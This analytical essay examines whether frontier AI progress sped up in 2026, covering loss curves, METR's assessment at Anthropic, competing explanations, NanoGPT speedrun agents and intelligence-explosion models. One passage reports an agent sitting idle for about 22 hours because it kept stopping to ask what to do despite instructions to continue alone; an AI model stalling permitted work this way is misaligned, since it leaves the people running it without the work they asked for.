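Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, is less dramatic. It falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic used different text, so its numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's. For later models, 机器之心 gives both the loss and the score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI.

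| Model | Date in 2026 | Status | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | released | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | released | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unnamed | August | internal | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unnamed | September | internal | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | September or November | released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unnamed | November | internal | 0.225 | 186.3 |

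Whether loss has fallen faster across Anthropic's recent releases depends on the date of Fable 5.2, which 机器之心 puts in September and other coverage puts in November. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal November model, it fell twice as fast, by 0.043 a year. But the earlier models were all released, so the fair comparison is with Fable 5.2. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.031 a year if the September date is right, and by 0.022, almost no acceleration, if the November date is right.

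METR's own reading is similar. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has probably fallen faster in 2026, though this is less clear than for OpenAI, partly because Anthropic never had OpenAI's flat period.

### Why capability indices show no matching jump

Neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's composite score, shows a break in trend in early 2026. Such a break might be expected if base models had suddenly improved so much faster.

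AECI can rise quickly even when loss barely falls. Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, released 11 months apart, loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 22 points. Over the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and AECI rose by 27 points. AECI rose by 24 points a year in the first period and 17 in the second, although nearly all the improvement in loss came in the second. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale RL.

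On 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. A reasoning model writes out many tokens of working before it answers, so its score depends on how well it predicts each token and how well it uses many tokens together. The loss reflects only the first ability, so RL can improve the second without changing the loss. ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need, so both abilities count towards the score. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

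On this account, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output tokens, and its progress in 2026 has come more from better base models. The combined score could rise steadily throughout only if the gains from output tokens slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up; otherwise the two would have added up to a visible jump. Moving researchers and chips from one to the other might produce this pattern, but METR has not shown that OpenAI did so. Giving old and new models the same tight limit on output would test the hypothesis directly. If it is right, scores under the limit should show the 2026 break and scores without it should not.

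In Ivanov's data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same base-model loss. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress therefore did not show up in base-model loss, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

The indices could also miss an acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay suggests that they may be biased towards straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do and developers train models in response to benchmarks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are increasingly hard to measure. A straight line on ECI is weak evidence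 against an acceleration among the most capable models, because few tests are still hard enough to tell them apart.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to study the company's progress. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings.

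Anthropic's progress, as measured by AECI, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks has been "about twice" as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

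The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. By contrast, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses itself, which would raise its internal index, AECI, above the scores that Epoch AI would give. Outsiders can't tell which of these possibilities are true without the scores on each benchmark.

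METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. By simple arithmetic, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. METR also thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life".

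The basis for the 80% is mostly not public. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of likely bottlenecks, which a reader would need to tell one cause from another. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list what it could not discuss. Even METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers, who had all the evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

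*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped to show whether safety work was keeping up.

### How far internal models are ahead

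Anthropic's internal August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.238 versus 0.237) but scored 3.6 points lower on AECI, so it was less capable. That difference came from Anthropic's later training. The internal September model beat Fable 5.2 on both measures. If Fable 5.2 came out in November, people at Anthropic had a better model about two months before the public had Fable 5.2.

In November the gap was 6.9 AECI points. dprkay estimates from METR's graph that the recent slope is about 29 points a year, and at that rate 6.9 points is 12 weeks of progress. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model was 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, or about ten weeks of progress at the 2026 pace. These conversions are crude, but both companies seem to have been two or three months ahead of their own public models.

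A fixed delay of that length doesn't distort estimates of pace, since it moves every point on the graph by the same amount, but a changing delay does. If companies start holding finished models back for longer, release dates will make progress look slower than it is internally, and if they start releasing models sooner, progress will look faster than it is. The internal date is also the relevant one for studying the link between AI and AI research. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan confirms the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic's own staff are using.

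The three internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, a rate of about 42 points a year. That is well above the slope in METR's data, which end in October. But three data points with dates known only to the month can't establish a new trend.

### Competing explanations

**Larger runs.** Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models. Moving to a larger size raises capability once, and the pace may fall back afterwards. dprkay refitted METR's data with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope after it, and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one rather than 1.9.

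METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. As dprkay points out, this could mean only that training budgets have kept doubling at their usual rate. Even then, one model's budget can be well above the trend and the next model's below it, so there could still have been a jump.

**Cheaper runs.** If capability has grown faster but training budgets have not, each FLOP must yield more capability than the old trend would have given. Suppose better methods and data supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and larger budgets the other half. For the total rate to rise from 1 to 1.9 while budgets still contribute 0.5, methods and data must now contribute 1.4, nearly three times as much. In this sense, the cost of training a model to a given capability has fallen faster than before.

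But that does little more than restate the finding. The efficiency gain could have come from AI assistance, RL or a lucky discovery, and it doesn't follow that cheap runs then helped researchers make the next discovery sooner. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear on this, are among the figures that Anthropic redacted. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, mentions as an indirect sign that the price of computation may be rising. This would happen if better algorithms were raising the value of each chip faster than manufacturers could add chips, but demand from paying customers would also push prices up.

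**A late start with RL.** In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, the user nostalgebraist responds to METR's assessment by attributing the industry's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic didn't speed up then, but it did by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup. This suggests to nostalgebraist that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI.

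Epoch AI's scores fit the description well. OpenAI's score rose only 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 14 points in the seven months to o1. Anthropic's rose about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, then 20 points a year to Opus 4.5. The months between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 fall in the period when METR suspects non-AI factors were at work.

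But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already a reasoning model and brought the largest gain in the table. Anthropic had the technique more than half a year before its break, so nostalgebraist's account needs an additional cause, such as a large increase in the amount of RL in the second half of 2025. The account also can't explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, which RL doesn't affect.

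*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also on LessWrong, gives the leading alternative explanation for OpenAI's loss, which is a backlog. According to gw, OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while ideas and chips accumulated. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph, OpenAI finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Several larger runs followed. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI's largest runs take three to four months, and gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for one or two overlapping increases in size. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without insisting that it is correct, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

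The loss curve fits this account. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's first gains of 2026 only brought it back to a level it had reached a year earlier with a much larger model. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. If the backlog is the full explanation, loss should return to falling at roughly that rate once the stored-up ideas and chips run out. That had not happened by November, since the unreleased model's loss was well below GPT-6.2's. The backlog was also specific to OpenAI, as Anthropic's loss had been falling all along.

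**AI doing research** is the only one of the five explanations that gives a single cause for what happened at both companies. METR, which has seen the redacted evidence, attributes most of what happened at Anthropic to it. Todd, writing some months before METR's assessment, was more doubtful. He judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

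The timing is also awkward. dprkay expects a considerable delay because a stronger model has to reach researchers, change how they work and then affect a training run that itself takes months. dprkay finds that the dates fit better if the acceleration started with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, than with Mythos Preview. METR's break comes a month before Opus 4.5.

Hiring is another possible explanation for the speed-up. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic has redacted. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, but adds that this inference is weaker if headcount or the computation available for experiments also began to grow faster. METR's assurance covers training computation, but most of a laboratory's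 research computation is used for other things.

The explanations can all be partly true. The simplest reading of the current evidence is that a backlog caused much of the fall in OpenAI's loss, more RL started Anthropic's acceleration, and AI assistance made a growing contribution during 2026. The size of AI assistance's contribution is the least certain and matters the most, because it is the one that could keep increasing. A few figures for each model, including internal ones, would narrow the estimate.

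| Explanation | Data to publish | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | Total FLOP of each model | Capability jumps only where FLOP jumps |
| Cheaper runs | FLOP needed for a fixed score, number and length of experiments | Costs fall first, then experiments multiply, then the pace rises |
| RL | FLOP spent on RL, scores before and after it | Most of the extra gain comes after pretraining |
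| Backlog | When researchers first found each improvement | Most of the 2026 methods date from 2024 and 2025 |
| AI doing research | Headcount, research computation, output of teams with and without the newest model | The pace rises more than staff and chips can explain |

If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's loss curve will flatten in 2027, which can be checked without any new disclosure. Anthropic's curve will be harder to interpret, because the delay to its next pretraining run may keep its loss flat for some months whatever caused the acceleration.

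## How cheaper training runs can speed up research

If cheaper training helped cause the acceleration of 2026, it probably did so by letting researchers learn faster. Most of a laboratory's research computation goes into experiments, so the effect should show up there first. When experiments need fewer FLOP, failed ideas use less computation. Researchers can run an experiment on the same chips and get the result sooner, or run it on fewer chips in the same time as before and use the rest to test other ideas.

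Cheaper training runs help research because most experiments fail. *AutoScientists* (2026), a study of AI agents that improve a small language model by trial and error, counts 15 useful changes in 83 experiments by a single agent and 11 in 71 by a team of agents. The success rate can be much lower. An agent run by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, found 20 improvements in 700 experiments (Kahn, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, 2026). If a run costs c and a fraction p of ideas work, each success costs about c/p. If c falls to a quarter of its original value, a team can test ideas that are a quarter as likely to work for the same cost per success.

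### Experiments that build on each other

Suppose a team wants to find the highest learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at which training stays stable. Each run shows only whether the rate it used was too high. With ten runs at once, the team can divide the range of possible rates into eleven parts and find which one contains the answer. If it does the runs in sequence, it can halve the range after each one, which narrows it to 1/1,024 of its original size.

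With runs of 1e25 FLOP, either plan takes 29 days on the 100,000-chip cluster from the first section, but the sequence gives an answer about 93 times more precise.

Many research questions depend on each other in this way. A new optimiser changes which learning rate is best, and two improvements that each work alone may do the same job, like the overlapping methods Gundlach and colleagues tested. So a team that tests ten ideas at once against the same starting model needs another round to find out which ones work together. Independent tests, such as repeating one recipe with ten different random starting weights, don't benefit from being run in order.

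Shorter runs speed up the whole research cycle by a smaller factor, because interpreting each result and planning the next run also take time. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that does both, and puts training at more than 90% of the elapsed time. If training takes 90% of the time, runs that are four times shorter make the full cycle about 3.1 times shorter. If interpreting and planning take as long as the run itself, the cycle becomes only 1.6 times shorter.

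### Three uses of a fourfold gain

Suppose a laboratory has the example cluster for 29 days, enough for 1e26 FLOP at a cost of about $139 million. A new method then makes training four times as efficient. The laboratory can use the gain in three ways.

| Choice | Runs | Days per run | Total FLOP | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, sooner | 1 | 7 | 2.5e25 | $35 million | The planned model, 22 days early |
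| More runs | 4 | 7 | 1e26 | $139 million | Four attempts at a model of that strength |
| Stronger model | 1 | 29 | 1e26 | $139 million | Effective compute of 4e26 |

The first choice saves time and money but adds no capability. It suits a company that has fallen behind a rival or needs its chips for customers. Doing more runs, one after another, lets researchers correct a mistake after a week and try again, and they can do this three times.

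Training the stronger model takes the full month, and nobody can apply its lessons to another run until that training is well under way. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, quadrupling effective compute adds 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23 points, which is roughly 40% of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A laboratory can also combine these options. Two trial runs of a week each would leave half the month for a final run with an effective compute of 2e26. The case for faster learning depends on how much of the saving goes into shorter or additional runs, and there is a well-known argument that very little does.

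### Amodei's reinvestment argument

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI companies would need more chips as training became cheaper. Many people had drawn the opposite conclusion in January 2025 from the low reported cost of DeepSeek's models. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. An improvement that doubles efficiency, which he calls a 2x compute multiplier, cuts the cost of a model that solves 40% to $5 million and one that solves 60% to $50 million.

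According to Amodei, companies often find improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. He guessed that the combined gain was about fourfold a year. He said companies use these gains to train smarter models, which are so valuable that companies keep spending the same amount or more on training.

If Amodei is right that the whole efficiency gain goes into stronger models, the argument that cheaper training allows more experiments doesn't apply to those models' training runs. The runs use as many FLOP and take as long as before, so researchers don't get through more cycles of trial and error. AI still advances faster, because each model is better than it would have been.

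The argument applies less well to research. Companies reinvest savings in smarter models because customers will pay for them, but nobody sells the small models that researchers use to test ideas, so a research team has more reason to spend the savings on extra runs. Amodei also notes that AI companies have far more chips than their headline models need, and use the rest to develop ideas and train models that aren't ready for release. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would be about 56 hours on all of those chips.

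Anthropic's record fits the argument only partly. Amodei expected laboratories to go on to train models costing billions of dollars. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each, or less than about $139 million at the prices used above, so Anthropic evidently didn't put all its growing resources into making the final runs for those models larger. That may change with the run planned for January, which would cost around $2 billion at the same prices if Nesov is right that it will take about 1.5e27 FLOP.

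### How much computation new ideas have needed

Cheaper runs would speed up the search for better methods most if the cost of experiments were holding it back. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated that cost for 36 pretraining innovations. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, including those inherited from earlier models in each family.

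For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He included ablations, which are runs with one component removed to see how much it matters. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips at once but only for a short time.

The Transformer paper used about 4e19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. The example cluster does that much arithmetic in one second. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP. Several of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to check that the answer was unchanged. One such method, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, still needed hardware with about 50 times the peak speed of an H100.

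Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on computation. About half would have been possible with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half with hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. He concludes that such caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the innovations that used a significant number of FLOP are getting more expensive. The number of FLOP they used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of their hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Both grew faster than the computing performance a dollar buys, which rose about 1.3-fold a year. If these trends continue, by 2028 the median innovation of this kind would take 1e24 FLOP and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would do that much computation in 29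 days.

The figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in larger models, methods that closed laboratories have kept secret, and all of post-training. Researchers therefore used more computation than the figures show. But they would probably have used it more carefully if they had had less, so the growth may partly reflect how much was available rather than how much they needed.

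Barnett's results support the view that small, cheap experiments can produce important ideas. They also suggest that the cost of training was not the obstacle for many of those ideas. Cheaper runs would have saved some time for an inventor who already had enough computation for the Transformer, but the inventor would still have had to think of it. Cheaper runs could help more with innovations that were more expensive to develop. Counting innovations doesn't measure their importance, though, because the Transformer counts the same as a minor change.

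### The NanoGPT speedrun

In a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, researchers keep shortening the same experiment. They train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text from a collection called FineWeb falls to 3.28 (in natural-log units, or about 4.7 bits per token). The organisers chose 3.28 to match Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, according to Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*, a copy of the project's documentation. Contestants can change the network, the optimiser and the code, and the fastest run holds the record.

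The record training time was 45 minutes in May 2024. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the improvements since January 2025, most of which saved less than 3%. Nearly 100 records brought the time down to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, a 45-minute run costs $12 and a 39.9-second run costs 18 cents, not counting the time to start the program.

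| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 214 seconds | 12.6-fold |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | 214 seconds | 81.2 seconds | 2.6-fold |
| May to October 2026, before Brunborg | 81.2 seconds | 39.9 seconds | 2.0-fold |

The records improved much more slowly after the first period, even though each experiment took a twelfth as long, which suggests that short runs were not the main driver of progress. Early contestants could borrow published techniques, while later ones increasingly had to invent their own. Three Yale students set the 81.2-second record. One of them, djdumpling (2026), writes in *modded nanoGPT WR* that they went through dozens of failed experiments to gain 0.6 seconds.

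Progress sped up again in mid-2026, when AI agents were also contributing. But most of that gain came from a single entry that combined many changes and cut the record from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. The list of records can't show how much of the faster pace came from agents, cheap runs or a few good ideas.

### Agents running experiments unattended

Short experiments suit AI agents because a computer can score the result and the agent can immediately try again. By spring 2026, the speedrun's official history credited four records jointly to an AI agent and a human. One agent, Station, found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed. In June, the AI company Recursive used an AI system to cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Yiping Wang collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). These gains are similar in size to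 those human contestants were making at the time.

Karpathy's experiment in March 2026 used an even simpler loop. His agent could edit a 630-line training program, and every experiment had the same time limit and was judged by a single number. Over two days, the agent averaged one experiment every four minutes. Karpathy then applied the 20 improvements it found to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. Critics told him that companies had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

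The largest of these efforts had agents run about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 use its idle chips to work on another track of the speedrun. On this track, contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings, and compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4 per experiment. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, ahead of the best human result of 2,990.

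The agents were good at tuning settings and at combining methods that people had already published. When Prime Intellect required them to come up with original ideas, they made no progress. They also sometimes gave up on a new optimiser before trying it with a suitable learning rate. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work. In its first session, Claude sat idle for about 22 hours because it kept stopping to ask what to do next, despite instructions to continue alone.

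Better models make better use of the same cheap runs. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on this track, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record had fallen to 2,600 steps by then, so a model that matched it would have closed 100% of the gap between the baseline and the record.

| Model | Experiments | Days | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
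| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 427 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3.7 | 8.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but closed less of the gap. The models used different software to run their experiments, which may explain some of the difference, but the number of experiments isn't enough to predict the result. Returns also diminish over time, as Fable 5 made half its progress in the first 24 hours and needed more than a week for the other half.

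Other developers are trying to cut the time that agents and chips spend waiting. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents works on post-training and shares a record of every result. After starting a training job, an agent can analyse a teammate's results or prepare another job while the first one runs. *Deep Researcher Agent* went through more than 500 cycles in over 30 days across four projects, or roughly four a day per project. It checks on training with ordinary software instead of a language model, which cuts the language model's cost from more than $50 a day to 8 cents.

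AI agents cannot yet take over AI research as a whole, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), which draws on early results from a test called InnovationEval. The agents do well when the goal is a single number and each attempt takes few resources, but a laboratory's hardest decisions often meet neither condition.

### From small models to large ones

The main speedrun uses a model with 124 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models in use. Yet some of the speedrun's discoveries have proved useful for much larger models. Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the speedrun in 2024, later helped to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

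Other records depend on the rules of the competition. Brunborg used the machine's idle processors to build a table of which tokens most often follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most likely next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On test passages that also appear in the table, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the gain, though, comes from common phrases and other ordinary text. The table is a clever way to reach a fixed loss in seconds, but a low loss from looking up the next word doesn't show that the model reasons better. Another record came from ruling out impossible tokens during the final test.

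Even a real improvement may help more or less as models grow, so a laboratory has to test it again at larger sizes. Karpathy expects laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models, then try the best ideas on larger and larger ones. The cost of those later tests limits how much cheap tests on small models can save.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas with 1e20 FLOP each, the best 100 with 1e21, the best ten with 1e22 and the best one with 1e23. Each stage uses 1e23 FLOP in total. If only the smallest runs become ten times cheaper, the whole process costs 22.5% less. The laboratory could instead test 10,000 ideas in the first stage for the same money, but it could still take only 100 of them to the second. The whole process becomes ten times cheaper only if the larger runs do too.

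## How much shorter training shortens the time between generations

When a laboratory halves its training time, the time between model generations falls by less than half, because researchers still have to work out what will make the new model better, and staff still have to test it and put it to use. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the time between generations was spent on training.

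### The cycle speed-up formula

Let p be training's share of the generation interval, and suppose training becomes k times faster. The rest of the interval, 1 − p, stays the same, and the training part shrinks to p/k. The whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates it with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. A cook who buys pre-cut vegetables spends one minute on preparation instead of 15, but the meal takes only 23% less time.

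| Training's share of the interval | Training 2x faster | Training 4x faster | Instant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05x | 1.08x | 1.11x |
| 25% | 1.14x | 1.23x | 1.33x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.60x | 2x |
| 75% | 1.60x | 2.29x | 4x |

If training takes up a quarter of the time between generations, even instant training would speed up the cycle by only a third. If it takes up three quarters, halving the training time would speed up the cycle by 60%.

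*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson's note for the research organisation Forethought, put training runs at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Those figures give a p of about 13% to 25%. For OpenAI in 2026, p may have been much higher. With estimated runs of three to four months and a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, p would be between 50% and 80% if those runs followed one another.

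Training's share of the cycle also grows when other work speeds up. Suppose a generation takes twelve months, three of them for training. If AI assistance halves the other nine months, training's share rises from 25% to 40%, and instant training would make the cycle 1.67 times as fast, rather than 1.33 times. If instead training becomes four times faster and the other work still takes nine months, training's share falls to about 8%, and another fourfold gain makes the cycle only 6% faster.

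### When runs overlap

The formula assumes that a laboratory finishes one step before it starts the next. In practice, it can begin a new model while an older one is still in training. If each model takes six months to build and a new one starts every two months, the laboratory finishes six models a year. But the second and third models are already under way when the first is finished, so its lessons can shape only the fourth and later designs.

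More models a year need not mean a shorter training run for each, as the example cluster of 100,000 chips shows. If the cluster works on one run of 1e26 FLOP at a time, it finishes a model every 29 days. If it works on three at once with staggered starts, each run gets a third of the chips and takes 87 days. A model still comes out every 29 days, but its methods are 58 days older than if the cluster had trained one model at a time.

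Research can overlap with training too. Suppose researchers need nine months to develop the next model's methods and training takes three. If they work on the next model while the current one trains, a new model arrives every nine months instead of every twelve. Faster training then doesn't shorten the interval between models, although each model arrives sooner after researchers settle its design. If training instead takes nine months and research three, the interval is still nine months, but halving the training time halves the interval, whereas the formula would have predicted a speed-up of only 1.6.

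This overlap requires research to continue without the model in training. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, argue that it can, even when AI does much of the research, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days while other research continues. Both analyses use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent evidence that the steps overlap this much.

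### Retraining once AI does the research

The time between generations matters most if AI systems take over AI research completely. Better AI would then find further improvements faster, which would produce still better AI, even with a fixed number of chips. Davidson calls this accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that, mathematically, capability can reach infinity by a fixed date if the time between generations shrinks towards zero fast enough, even if every generation adds the same amount. It can't if every generation takes the same time, however large each improvement is. For example, if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. If every generation needs at least three months of training, no more than eight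 fit.

Davidson's simple model therefore lets training time shrink. It has two steps in series, improving the software and retraining the AI, where software means everything that makes AI better apart from more chips. He roughly estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. But the whole cycle runs twice as fast only if retraining also takes half as long. A lab can halve retraining time by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the FLOP, rather than a better model with the same FLOP. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every doubling of software, with retraining it would double after every two, and the acceleration would take twice as long.

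The estimate of five is uncertain, and Davidson thinks it could be as low as two or above ten. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a formula for it. If N is the number of software doublings needed to double the pace, then

$$\frac{1}{N} = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

r is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and q is how many times the pace doubles when the amount of research labour working in parallel doubles. With r at 2.5 and q at 0.3, N is between five and six. The value of 2.5 was chosen as typical of cases in which progress accelerates. The median estimate of r for all cases is 1.2, which gives an N of 20, and retraining then adds only 5%. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

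Retraining therefore makes little difference in their simulations. They put the chance that an explosion fits at least three years of AI progress into one year at 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress in one year, the figures are 19% and 17%. The slightly higher chances with retraining could be due to random variation between simulations, but retraining also makes a slowdown more gradual in their model, because a laboratory can do longer training runs again once progress slows.

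### Davidson's spreadsheet

Davidson's other model gives a much longer delay. It starts just after a lab has trained an AI that can do all AI research, using 1e29 FLOP over 100 days. Training methods then start to double in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. Each new method improves the AI immediately in the version without retraining, while in the version with retraining the lab spends half its compute on research and half on continuing to train the AI.

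A new method then improves only the training that comes after it. The first 100 days of training used the old methods, and it takes a long time for better training to outweigh that period. After 60 more days, the AI's total effective training compute has risen only from 1e29 to 1.6e29 FLOP. The AI researchers improve slowly at first, so they find new methods slowly.

The table gives the months until capability becomes infinite in the spreadsheet. In reality some other limit would stop it earlier.

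| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the middle row, retraining more than triples the time, from five months to 16. In the simple model, the increase would be only a third, from three doublings to four. Part of the gap may arise because the spreadsheet allocates only half the computation to research when there is retraining. Davidson's main explanation is the length of training runs when the explosion starts.

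In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives suddenly, and progress is already ten times faster when the laboratory has just finished a 100-day training run. In the simple model, the laboratory has shortened its runs in step with progress all along, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to ten days by the time progress was ten times faster. With a 30-day first run, the spreadsheet's delay falls from about threefold to twofold, which fits this explanation.

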